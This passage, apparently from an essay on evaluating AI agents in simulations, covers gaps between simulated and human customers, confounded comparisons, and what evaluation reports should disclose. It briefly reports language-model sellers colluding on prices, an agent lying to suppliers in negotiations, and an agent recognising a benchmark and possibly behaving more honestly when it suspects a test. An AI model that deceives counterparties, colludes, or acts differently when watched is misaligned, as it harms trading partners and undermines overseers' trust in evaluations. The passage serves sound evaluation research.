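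The second experiment is the comparison with 451 people, which showed that simulated customers were too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a customer-service test with 165 airline and retail tasks. It kept the agent, GPT-5.2, and the scoring the same and changed only who played the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose language models as customers. The highest rate was 77.8%, but this is the best of many simulators, so it probably overstates the typical gap. Differences in the transcripts may explain the higher rates. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and it almost never sent a short message. The simulated customers also tended to volunteer all the details at once, so the agent rarely had to ask.

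The choice of model to play the customer also affects the agent's score. In the experiment with simulated shoppers that Caban cites, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the customer model. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They also found that simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct a simulated score.

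### How a test can mislead

A more realistic world usually differs from the old one in several ways. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the models playing customers with people, the customers' politeness, patience and completeness all changed at once. Their result shows that the simulation made the agent look better than it was, but not which of these differences was responsible. They also tried prompting a simulator to act more like a person. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall score for resembling them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

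Adding a regulator and two more shops to make the Arena more lifelike would create the same problem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three language-model sellers that took future profits into account priced 36% above a competitive benchmark. With four sellers the figure was 11%, and with five it was 3%. The extra shops alone might end the cartel, and observers would wrongly attribute the change to the regulator.

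Checking a simulation against its own rules will not reveal that the rules are wrong. In the Cairo project, real technicians missed 3 of 5 promised times, while the simulated ones who did the wiring kept all 20. Auditors who compared each run with the file of facts found nothing wrong, because the file made those technicians punctual. Ahmed and Khalil noticed the problem only when they compared the simulated rate with the real record. They estimated that the agents with the note would have lost about 0.04 lamps each with realistic delays of up to an hour, but 1.2 to 2.3 with two-hour delays on the day of collection. Andon Labs could make the same comparison for late deliveries and refused discounts, using the emails from its real shops.

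The comparison can also mislead researchers if the agent recognizes the benchmark, as Fable 5.2 did. The agent might think the first supplier who checks its claims is a new trap, and become more honest because it suspects a test. Researchers can keep the altered version unpublished and compare how often the agent mentions a simulation in each world. More mentions in the altered world would suggest that the new supplier made the agent more suspicious as well as changing its reward for lying. This check misses any suspicion the agent doesn't write down.

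Finally, a behaviour may disappear only because nothing triggers it any more. If the new supplier is so strict that the agent stops negotiating, the number of lies will fall even though the agent is as willing to lie as ever. Counting lies per negotiation partly corrects for this. A better check is to put the trigger back. After six simulated months with careful suppliers, the agent could meet one that believes everything. If it starts lying again, the careful suppliers had only suppressed the tendency, though that would still help a shop whose suppliers keep records.

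### What a report must disclose

Readers can rarely run these tests themselves, so they depend on what the researchers publish. In the system card that covers Claude Fable 5, Anthropic compares the model's best Vending-Bench 2 result from any reasoning setting, $5,680.26, with $5,787.43 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs or a margin of error. Luck also tends to inflate the best of several averages, so these figures can't show which model runs a shop better. Ahmed and Khalil set a better example by releasing their simulation, every trial, the audits and an edited record of the real attempt.

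Before anyone can judge a claim about an agent's behaviour, the report needs to disclose:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting, the full prompt, the tools and the memory limits
- who or what played each supplier, customer and worker, and which records they could see
- the number of runs, the result of each one, and how the researchers chose the episodes they describe
- the meaning of every ± and interval, and whether a score is the best of several settings
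- how many chances the agent had to misbehave, and the rule for counting a case
- every nudge, blocked action and change to the set-up, with its date
- any sign that the agent recognised a test
- any run in which the researchers changed one feature, including those that made no difference
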